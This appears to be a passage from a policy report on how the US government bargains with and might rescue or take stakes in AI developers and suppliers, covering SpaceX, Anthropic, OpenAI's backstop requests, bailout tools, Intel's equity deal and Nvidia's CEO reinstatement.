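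The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the administration had since reviewed SpaceX's federal contracts. An official at the General Services Administration asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to list their agreements with the company. The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials concluded that they could not cancel most of the contracts because the work was too important to the military and NASA. The government did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check how hard the officials looked for substitutes.

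Carrying out Musk's threat would have had immediate effects because NASA needs SpaceX to prepare and fly every mission, whereas the Pentagon could go on running a copy of Claude that Anthropic had already delivered. A replacement spacecraft also takes years to build and certify. The Pentagon had another rocket supplier, United Launch Alliance, but in April 2025 it assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 national security launches it awarded for the coming years.

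Even so, SpaceX's leverage over the government had limits. Musk backed down quickly because his company also had billions of dollars of federal work to lose. The government's dependence protected SpaceX from sudden cancellation of its contracts, but it also gave officials a reason to look for alternatives. The Washington Post reported that they had begun urging other space companies to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster.

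### What defence mergers did to bargaining

The US defence industry shows how a government can lose alternative suppliers. In 1993, as budgets fell after the Cold War, Pentagon leaders told contractors at a dinner later nicknamed the "Last Supper" that many of them would have to merge or close. The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of tactical missile suppliers from 13 to three.

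A buyer with only one possible supplier has trouble judging a fair price, let alone getting one. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited 47 spare parts from TransDigm, an aircraft-parts company that was the only manufacturer of most of them, and found that it had earned excessive profits on 46. After the audit and pressure from Congress, TransDigm refunded $16.1 million, a small sum for the Pentagon.

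The pattern is less simple for large weapons. *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) found that mergers led to more contracts awarded without competition, and to more contracts under which the government covers the supplier's costs and so bears the risk of overruns. But it found no significant rise in the cost of major weapons. Carril and Duggan inferred that the government kept prices down because it was such an important customer.

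That restraint would be weaker with AI developers because they sell mostly to businesses and consumers. A missile maker that loses the Pentagon may have few other buyers, but an AI developer can keep growing without it. This may help explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies instead of simply cancelling its contract.

### When dependence protects a company

Government dependence protects a company most when no substitute is ready and the service stops as soon as the company withdraws. SpaceX met both conditions for astronaut flights. Anthropic was also the military's only supplier for some classified work, but rivals could take over within months, and Claude kept running in the meantime. The time needed to replace a supplier seems to matter more than its current share of the work. Developers might gain more leverage if agencies needed constant updates, or if one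 company's model were far ahead of the rest. The government's interest in Mythos suggests how developers could gain that leverage.

A government is more tempted to coerce a company when it values the company's product, can find another supplier fairly soon and can hurt the company's other business, as was the case with Anthropic. The company's conduct also matters, since the government did not threaten rivals that accepted its terms. In this dispute, Anthropic's importance to national security brought pressure on the company to remove restraints it had placed on its own product, rather than freeing it from restraint.

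Using several suppliers makes each one easier to drop, but the government still depends on the industry as a whole. If every developer refused the same military use, the Pentagon would have no other supplier. Seventeen former national security officials fear that developers will instead stop setting limits, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In a brief supporting a rehearing, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get the company excluded.

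## Would governments rescue a failing AI developer?

US officials said in November 2025 that the government would not rescue a failing AI developer. At the time, no large developer was about to run out of money, and refusing had no downside for them.

### What OpenAI asked for and what officials refused

OpenAI had been asking for public support for months before anyone there used the word "backstop". In March 2025 it proposed that the White House use "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support AI infrastructure. In a white paper published that September, it suggested federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips in bulk, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PYMNTS.

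OpenAI made its most detailed request in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The credit was due to rise to 35 percent of the investment in 2026, so a $10 billion data centre that fully qualified would have saved its owner $3.5 billion in tax. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of transformers, cables and other scarce parts. He suggested that the first money could come from the Defense Production Act and the Energy Department's loan office.

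Ten days earlier, in a podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as it insures nuclear power plants. Altman replied that the government is in effect "the insurer of last resort" for anything sufficiently huge, as financial crises had shown, and that he expected this to hold for AI. He added that he did not want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, transcript, 2025).

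On 5 November, the day the podcast came out, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company wanted banks, private equity and a government "backstop" to help finance its chips. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* recounts that the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly". She then wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that industry and government both had to play their part.

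Altman went further on 6 November, writing on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. His denial is consistent with Lehane's letter, which requested loans for suppliers and a tax credit for data centres but no guarantee of OpenAI's own debts. It is harder to reconcile with the September white paper, if Bloomberg described it correctly, because a guarantee on a developer's chip purchases protects the developer's lenders. Altman also did not retract his prediction that the government will end up as the insurer of last resort, and a lender who believes it can expect government support whether or not OpenAI wants it.

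Sacks published his refusal on the same day as Altman's post. On 7 November, unnamed officials said that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Senator Warren wanted this in writing. In a letter of 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she gave Sacks and the head of the science office until 1 December to answer five questions, including whether officials had met AI companies about a backstop and whether anyone had prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit" one. Warren objected to putting taxpayers at risk for a company that had lost $13.5 billion in six months, more than three times its revenue, but not to tax credits and loan guarantees as such.

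### Why a refusal may not bind

Sacks was no longer AI czar by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). His promise on X does not bind his successors, and the commitment problem would have made it doubtful even if he had stayed.

Suppose a developer's collapse would cost the country $100 billion, counting unpaid lenders, lost output and disrupted services, and a rescue would cost $60 billion. Once the developer is failing, a rescue would save the country $40 billion, even if officials had promised not to attempt one. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they give the promise little weight.

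A promise not to rescue the developer might still have left the country better off if anyone had believed it. Suppose a developer that expects no help borrows cautiously and has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, while one that expects help takes more risk and has a 10 percent chance. The country then loses an average of 5 a year if everyone believes the refusal (5 percent of 100) and 6 if they expect a rescue (10 percent of 60). The government would prefer the first outcome, but it cannot bring it about just by announcing a refusal. Once a crisis comes, it is too late to make the developer more cautious, and the government will compare a loss of 60 with a rescue to a loss of 100 without one.

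The government would not want to commit to refusing rescues if the expectation of help raised the chance of failure only to 7 percent. Rescues would then cost 4.2 a year on average, less than the 5 that a firm refusal costs. The case for a firm refusal therefore depends on how strongly developers and their lenders respond to the prospect of help, which nobody has measured.

Officials could make a refusal believable by making it more harmful to break. In the first example, they would let the developer fail if a rescue also did more than 40 in other harm, such as lost elections or riskier borrowing by other companies. The political damage could be severe. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that President Obama's administration was hobbled by the belief that he had rescued the bankers and left ordinary people to fend for themselves.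 They want Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, to refuse an AI rescue. Horowitz urges Republicans to do the same.

However, such opposition can give way quickly in a panic. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the banks, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version.

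The present administration has already softened its position on a related question, whether to shield AI companies from liability. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Less than two months later, the White House asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. No company was failing at the time, so this is only weak evidence of what the Treasury would do in a crisis.

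Officials' refusal to rescue a developer is also easier to believe when they have a cheaper option. If an orderly bankruptcy that kept the developer's models running would cost the country 30, officials could credibly refuse to spend 60 on its creditors.

### When one developer fails and when many do

Sacks's argument that others would take a failed company's place is strongest when only one company fails. Its customers could move to rivals, although the Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that some would need months. Its staff would find work quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Albergotti argues that a technology company's failure "usefully scatters" its talent. Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and a rival could hardly serve them all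 without taking over many of the data centres that OpenAI rents.

The rival would need money to do that. In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed why this matters for banks. When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it. When many fail, the survivors cannot afford them all, so outsiders buy the rest cheaply and run them less well than other banks would. The government then does better to rescue some of the failing banks.

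Suppose there are five AI developers. Each would be worth $10 billion to another developer but only $4 billion to an outside buyer, and each survivor can afford to buy one failed rival. If one developer fails, a rival buys it and no value is lost. If four fail, the survivor buys one and outsiders buy the other three, which destroys $18 billion of value. A rescue that cost the public $12 billion would be wasteful in the first case and worthwhile in the second.

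Acharya and Yorulmazer worried mainly about how banks would respond to this. A bank that fails alone gets no help, so banks have a reason to make the same bets, so that if they fail, they fail together. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reached a related result in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). Some kinds of help, such as a cut in interest rates, reach every borrower, so a government will use them only when many borrowers are in trouble. When other banks take on risky short-term debt, such help becomes more likely, and a cautious bank gives up profit without gaining much safety.

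AI developers share many risks because they rely on the same investors, chips and data-center providers. CoreWeave alone has contracts worth $35 billion with Meta and about $22 billion with OpenAI, and reportedly has major deals with Microsoft and Anthropic, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. But nobody has shown that developers copy one another in the hope of a joint rescue, and fear of falling behind would produce the same spending. Both models also describe banks, which can fail together within days.

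Sacks's argument also assumes that a country has several developers. France has only one well-known developer of general-purpose models, Mistral, so if Mistral failed, the French government could not count on another French company to replace it. A government that had backed Mistral to avoid depending on foreign AI would probably not accept American or Chinese models as substitutes.

### The tools and their legal limits

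A rescue need not protect everyone with a stake in the developer. Owners want their shares to keep some value and creditors want repayment, while customers, including the government, mostly need the models to keep running. The US government has at least six ways to intervene, and they protect these groups to different degrees.

| Tool | Main limits | Who or what it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Must be open to many solvent borrowers | Mainly lenders to the industry |
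| Defense Production Act | Must serve national defence; small budget | Production, and sometimes the producer's creditors |
| Federal loan programmes | Purposes set by Congress; loans should be repayable | Creditors, and owners if the company recovers |
| Government share purchase | Legal authority often unclear | Creditors first; owners keep a smaller share |
| Arranged takeover | Needs a willing buyer and competition approval | Service and usually creditors; owners get what the buyer pays |
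| Bankruptcy with service continued | Needs court approval and new money | Models, staff and service; creditors in part; owners rarely |

Before 2010 the Federal Reserve could lend to a single company in an emergency, as it did to the insurer AIG in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act ended that. The Fed now needs the Treasury secretary's approval and adequate collateral, and it may not lend to insolvent borrowers or design a programme to keep one company out of bankruptcy. Its own rules also require that at least five borrowers be eligible. So it could do little for OpenAI alone, but it could lend to the many funds and insurers that hold data-centre debt. In 2020 it bought companies' bonds through such programmes, with Treasury money to absorb the first losses. These limits make a joint failure easier to rescue than a single one, which adds to the incentive that Farhi and Tirole described.

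The Defense Production Act has looser conditions but much less money. The president can use it to fund production through purchases, grants, loans and guarantees after finding the product essential to national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched that requirement to subsidise industries they favour. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most such subsidies, but a recent case supports his argument. In 2026 the administration found oil refining essential to defence and offered refineries up to $150 million, as BIC Magazine's *DOE deploys defense funds to resuscitate U.S. refineries* reports. AI could probably qualify by the same reasoning.

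The act is stricter about loan guarantees. It has long barred those whose main purpose is to prevent a bankruptcy, unless the president certifies to Congress that the bankruptcy would seriously harm defence production. The budget is a tighter limit than these rules. The refinery money comes from $1 billion that Congress appropriated for energy projects, and that whole sum is about a fiftieth of what CoreWeave owes. The president can also use the act to make a company fill government orders before others, but that does not help a company that cannot pay for its electricity.

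Federal loan programmes have more money, though most of it is for other purposes. The Energy Department had $147 billion in time-limited lending authority in October 2026, according to EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026). The department could finance a power station that supplies a data centre, but it could not simply pay a developer's overdue rent. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, must direct part of its lending to AI and nine other fields. The bank's authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026).

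The Pentagon may be willing to lend far more to one company than it has before. ProPublica's *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr* reports that the Pentagon has considered a $15 billion loan to Hadrian, a start-up that builds automated factories for weapons parts. The loan would be almost twice investors' valuation of the company and ten times the largest deal in the Pentagon's recent run of lending. The Pentagon disputes the figure and describes the talks as early. Former defence officials worried that the government would lend Hadrian money and then award it contracts to repay the loan with. This circular financing would give the government a reason to keep buying from Hadrian even if its work was poor.

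The government can also buy shares, and by September 2026 it had done so in 34 companies, including Intel. The Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* notes that the administration had not published a formal legal opinion to justify these purchases, and that the law behind one recent Pentagon deal allows support for defence suppliers but does not expressly allow the Pentagon to own part of them. New share capital helps creditors most, because the company must pay its debts before shareholders receive anything. If the company survives, its existing owners hold a smaller share of it.

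An arranged takeover might cost the public nothing. Officials could encourage a richer company such as Microsoft or Google to buy the failing developer, and competition authorities could approve the deal quickly. But the buyer would want concessions. In 2008 JPMorgan agreed to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns only after the Fed promised to lend about $30 billion against assets that JPMorgan did not want. A takeover also leaves fewer developers, so the next failure would be harder to absorb.

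A company can keep operating through bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the US code, its creditors cannot seize its assets while it reorganises, and it can abandon leases it no longer wants. It can also borrow new money, which the court usually lets it repay before its old debts. If a developer owed $50 billion and spent $1 billion a month more than it earned, a government loan of $6 billion would keep its models running for six months while the court looked for a buyer. The public would risk $6 billion instead of $50 billion, and the old creditors would bear their own losses.

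General Motors went through a version of this in 2009, but an AI developer would be harder to keep intact. Its researchers could leave for rivals within days, and buyers might then pay much less for what remained. The government would also have to stop a foreign rival from buying the models. Even so, this option protects the service at the lowest public cost. Preparing for it in advance would also make a government's refusal to rescue the developer more credible than repeating the refusal would.

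### What borrowing costs reveal

Lenders should charge a company less interest if they think the government might rescue it. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it did. They expect to lose 6 percent of the loan a year, so they need a spread (the extra interest over the rate on a safe loan) of 6 percentage points. If they think there is a 40 percent chance that the government would cover the loss, they expect to lose only 3.6 percent and can accept a spread of 3.6 points. On $10 billion of debt, the company saves $240 million a year, even if no rescue ever takes place.

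Credit default swaps give a public measure of the spread for some companies. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $100 of debt at 100 basis points costs $1 a year. KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* reports that the fee for insuring CoreWeave's debt passed 1,100 basis points for the first time in October 2026, which implied a default risk of about 63 percent over five years. The fee was 1,314 basis points in November, according to Horowitz, who cites Reuters.

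The higher figure means that insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost $13.14 a year. If lenders expected to lose 60 percent in a default and saw no chance of a rescue, that price would imply a default risk of about 22 percent a year (13.14 divided by 60). If they saw a 40 percent chance of a government rescue, the same price would imply about a 37 percent chance each year that CoreWeave would get into trouble. We therefore cannot tell from the spread alone how much of a guarantee lenders assume.

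The swap fee can rule out a strong guarantee, because it would have been close to zero if lenders had been sure of a rescue. Even if they thought CoreWeave had a 50 percent chance of trouble each year, a fee of 1,314 basis points would imply at most a 56 percent chance of rescue. Swap sellers also charge extra for bearing risk, so the true chances of default may be lower than all these figures suggest.

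Other factors also distort CoreWeave's price. Nvidia has agreed to buy its unused computing capacity until April 2032, which should lower the spread whatever the government does. Trading is also thin. KSL notes that fewer than ten swaps a day may trade even for a large company, so a small deal can move the price. CoreWeave's fee fell from more than 1,140 basis points to nearly 1,038 in a single day, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The company had not defaulted or signalled that it might. Its chief executive said that its orders more than covered its debts, and Deutsche Bank estimated those orders at over $100 billion.

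CoreWeave is also a supplier to developers, so its spread would not show whether investors expect the government to rescue OpenAI. A better test would compare a developer's bond prices just before and after news that changed the chance of a rescue but not the business itself. Sacks's refusal was such news, but OpenAI had no publicly traded bonds at the time. For banks, rating agencies publish one rating that assumes outside support and one that does not, and researchers use the gap to estimate the subsidy. Without similar evidence for developers, the claim that an implicit guarantee already lets them borrow more cheaply remains unproven.

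### When a rescue would be worth the money

A rescue makes most sense when a developer's business is sound but investors have panicked. A temporary loan could then preserve a valuable company, and the government might get its money back. Some developers might qualify. Anthropic reported $6.6 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026, although it made an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion, according to Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble?*. Investors' mood can also change faster than the business itself. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and fell more than 20 percent within about a day, as Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* reports.

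But the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that month that AI companies were "really printing money". If he is right, they should be able to find private lenders, and the case for public money is weak.

Supporters of a rescue can also appeal to national security. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, reasoned that if winning the AI race against China really is existential, public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". His conclusion depends on that premise, and even someone who accepts it would have to explain why the country needs to save the developer's creditors as well as its models and researchers.

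The case against rescue is strongest when a developer is failing because it has too few customers. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, but that businesses and consumers will spend only $3.6 trillion on AI in that time, according to The Daily Upside. The forecast could easily be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a loan would pay for computers that nobody wants to rent. The money might do more good helping workers who lost their jobs. House Democrats proposed something similar in an October 2026 draft resolution against bailouts.

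Fairness also counts against saving the creditors. By November some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18 percent a year, and lenders earn that much because they might lose their money. If the government covered their losses, the public would bear a risk that the lenders had already charged for. Bank depositors are in a different position, since they earn little interest and most cannot judge whether the bank is sound.

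If a single American developer failed, the government would probably encourage a sale or pay to keep the models running through a bankruptcy, and let the owners and many creditors lose money. It would be much more likely to protect creditors if several developers failed together and their lenders stopped financing other businesses. The Fed could support those lenders under existing law, but a large rescue of the developers themselves would probably need new money from Congress.

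## Government shareholdings and intervention in company leadership

A government that owns part of a company has a stake in its success long before the company needs a rescue. By early December 2026 the second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money went into the chipmaker Intel. No frontier AI developer is known to have given the government shares, although OpenAI has offered to. In November the White House also helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back, although the government owned no shares in the company.

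### How a stake changes incentives

When a government owns shares in a company, the public gains if the share price rises, but the government also writes rules that affect that price. Suppose it owns 10 percent of an AI developer and is considering a safety rule that would delay the developer's next model. The rule would prevent $1 billion in accident damage. It would also send customers to a US rival whose models already comply, lowering the developer's market value by $20 billion and raising the rival's by the same amount. The country would be $1 billion better off, but the public's stake would lose $2 billion in value, and an official who had to answer for that loss might reject the rule.

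A government that owns no shares still has some interest in company profits, because it taxes them. In this example, though, the rival would pay more tax as the developer paid less, so tax revenue would barely change. Owning shares in only one of the two companies gives the government a reason to care which one wins.

Officials may never do these calculations, and most rules affect share prices much less. However, a rising share price is easier to show voters than an accident that never happened. Primack (2026) points out in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that Trump regularly touts Intel's gains since the government bought shares.

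### The Intel deal

Intel was short of money in 2025. It had lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024, and the Trump administration was withholding subsidies that the Biden administration had awarded it under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support US chip factories.

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, in exchange for $8.9 billion. The average price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. All the money came from earlier awards. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS Act grants, which the government would release quickly, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Trump later wrote that the country "paid nothing for these Shares", which he valued at about $11 billion.

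In return, Intel got most of its money sooner and with fewer conditions. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the two sides dropped the project milestones for the accelerated grants. The government also gave up its rights to claw back some of the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in profits. Tierney (2025) objected in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that conditional grants had become permanent capital without conditions. The government gained as a shareholder but lost some of its means of ensuring that Intel built the factories.

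The government has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote as Intel's directors recommend, except on a few matters such as actions that would break the agreement or badly damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. If Intel sold that business when Intel's shares were worth $80, the government could buy $19 billion worth of shares for less than $5 billion, largely at other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason not to sell the business, even though the government's stake is formally passive.

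Intel's directors may not have felt free to refuse. On 7 August Trump called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. They met four days later, and Trump said Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences. Board papers quoted by Primack also mention the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", which might help Intel with customers.

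These details come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) calls the deal extortion and argues that no law allows the government to own Intel shares. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the agreement made the remaining grants available at once. The complaint quotes Intel's own papers, but Paisner chose which to cite, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. If the quotations are representative, officials were hinting at favours for Intel before the government owned any of it.

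### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

Altman first pitched a government stake in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI called publicly for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, OpenAI executives had suggested by July that each of the leading US developers give 5 percent of its equity to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

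Altman argued that giving the US government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI was the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. According to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), the company was also trying to ease political pressure. The White House had just asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. Whatever Altman's motives, a government that owned part of the company would have had a financial reason to let it sell the model more widely.

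Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a pool of state-owned investments. Semafor reported both ideas in June and described the talks as early and undecided. The choice would affect who resisted strict regulation. Under Bessent's plan, millions of families could see their children's savings shrink when a rule hurt AI companies. Lutnick's plan would leave the shares with the state, and officials might be tempted to use them to influence the companies.

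Most of the industry was unenthusiastic. Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly to the idea, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed it with the White House. Anthropic mentioned sovereign wealth funds and individual capital accounts in a policy paper, but a source familiar with the matter said the company had not discussed a stake with the administration, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. A lobbyist who spoke to Semafor doubted that any AI company would seriously pursue the plan, even those that had praised it.

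The Intel deal would be hard to copy. The government had unpaid grants to exchange for Intel's shares, but buying 5 percent of OpenAI at the March valuation would cost nearly five times as much as the Intel stake. If the companies gave the shares away, the arrangement might still need an act of Congress. The public could also wait years for any cash. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects AI companies to pay no normal dividends "for a very long time", so a fund would have to sell shares to raise money.

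Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the government's reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to favour both over a new competitor, or over free models that take away their customers. The government would also have more to lose from any safety rule that lowered profits across the industry. By early December 2026 no developer had announced an agreement to hand over shares, so the 5 percent plan was still a proposal.

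### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia publishes some AI models, but it is mainly a chip supplier rather than a frontier AI developer. Its case is still useful because it shows what officials did when trouble at one company threatened the whole AI boom.

Jensen Huang resigned after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife. One of his affairs was with Alice Huang, an unrelated businesswoman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, the Chinese government denies that she was a spy, and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026 and announced it the next day, according to company filings cited in International Business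 Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

Nvidia's shares then fell by roughly 30 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell for seven days in a row. Huang said he would be honoured to return, but on 17 November the board's chairman said the directors did not intend to take him back.

Trump had at first suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, as a replacement. He became more convinced that Nvidia needed Huang as he watched the market and heard from executives such as Elon Musk, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Hindustan Times. Trump told the newspaper that he had wanted to call the board earlier but might not have succeeded, and that his chances improved as Nvidia's shares fell.

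On the weekend of 21–22 November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with directors and their lawyers. The directors heard that Jensen Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the government would not object to his return. They wanted the attorney general himself to confirm this, and he was willing to. The assurances did not cover Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the CIA director took no part in the effort to reinstate him. Rubio had warned Trump about Alice Huang in May and was angry when he heard the news.

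On Sunday the board questioned Huang for hours and voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia announced the decision on Monday before the stock market opened, and the chairman said it was in the best interests of stockholders, employees and customers. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, as Action News Jax reported. Huang has denied that the president pressured the board. Reassurance is hard to separate from pressure here because the officials who gave the assurances belonged to an administration that was also investigating Nvidia's customers and deciding where Nvidia could sell its chips.

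The Washington Post reported a more serious allegation, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to get Huang reinstated. Three unnamed people described the talks, including an administration official who said the act could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" and that neither man had made such a proposal. According to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the report, it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia, and the directors did not see the discussions as a threat. Bill Greenwalt, who studies the act at the American Enterprise Institute, said its text does not support locking Nvidia into government contracts.

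Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 percent on the day of the announcement, to $165.05, and the S&P 500 rose by 4.7 percent. Nvidia's shares had previously fallen by 30 percent, so they were still about 8 percent below their price before the fall, and far below their October peak of $239.24. Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, compared the reinstatement to "wallpapering over mold".

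Trump then spoke of buying a stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on the day of the rebound that he would have "loved" one but worried about charges of insider trading. A day later he said it was "probably not too late", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. On 1 December White House officials told Semafor to take the idea seriously, and Nvidia's shares rose again. But Trump had reportedly not raised it with the company, and nobody had announced a size or price. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia also has no large unpaid grant that the government could convert into shares.

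### The December hearings

After his return, Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. According to lawmakers quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he said that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony and had solicited a $25 million donation from Nvidia for Trump's new ballroom. Nvidia's general counsel testified the next day, and lawmakers said that he had contradicted Huang.

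On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them to China, and said it would now require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat both criticised him in their opening statements. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations but does not view the company as a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to a classified hearing on 9 December, and Lutnick was due to testify about export controls on 17 December.

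The White House therefore did not obtain, and may not have sought, a general amnesty for Nvidia. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. But Bessent had complained that other agencies wanted the listing months earlier and that Commerce delayed it. That delay is a clearer example of possible regulatory forbearance than the reinstatement, though the administration's trade talks with China could explain it at least as well as a wish to protect Nvidia.

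The case shows that a government can defend a company's share price without owning shares in it. Trump said that the market's fall had "probably" influenced him, and he was privately worried about what a collapse of Nvidia would do to the economy. He may have had other reasons too. Huang was a friend, Trump held tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, and some officials valued Huang's support for American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The White House says that outside institutions manage the president's investments and denies any conflict of interest.

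A developer might not get the same help. Nvidia was so large that a fall in its shares could pull down the whole market within days, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Huang returned. Altman got his job back in 2023 through the employees' revolt, without a president's help. A listed developer as large as Nvidia would be more comparable, especially if its shares made up much of Americans' retirement savings.

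### Arguments for and against public stakes

Intel is the strongest example in favor of public stakes. The government's holding was worth $36 billion in April 2026, about $27 billion more than the money it had exchanged for the shares. If it had paid the grants without taking shares, the public would have received none of that gain. Altman applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if a few companies grow rich while many workers lose income, a public holding would give everyone part of the profits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Investing US Funds in Intel Is Strategy, Not Socialism* (2025) also offers a precedent, citing the US Postal Service as evidence that the federal government has long owned services it considered critical.

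The government's gain on its Intel shares is weak evidence for government shareholdings in general. The gain is unrealized, it comes from one company during a boom in chip shares, and other shareholders paid for part of it because the government bought below the market price. A tax on AI profits would also share the gains with the public, without requiring officials to choose companies, but Congress would have to pass it.

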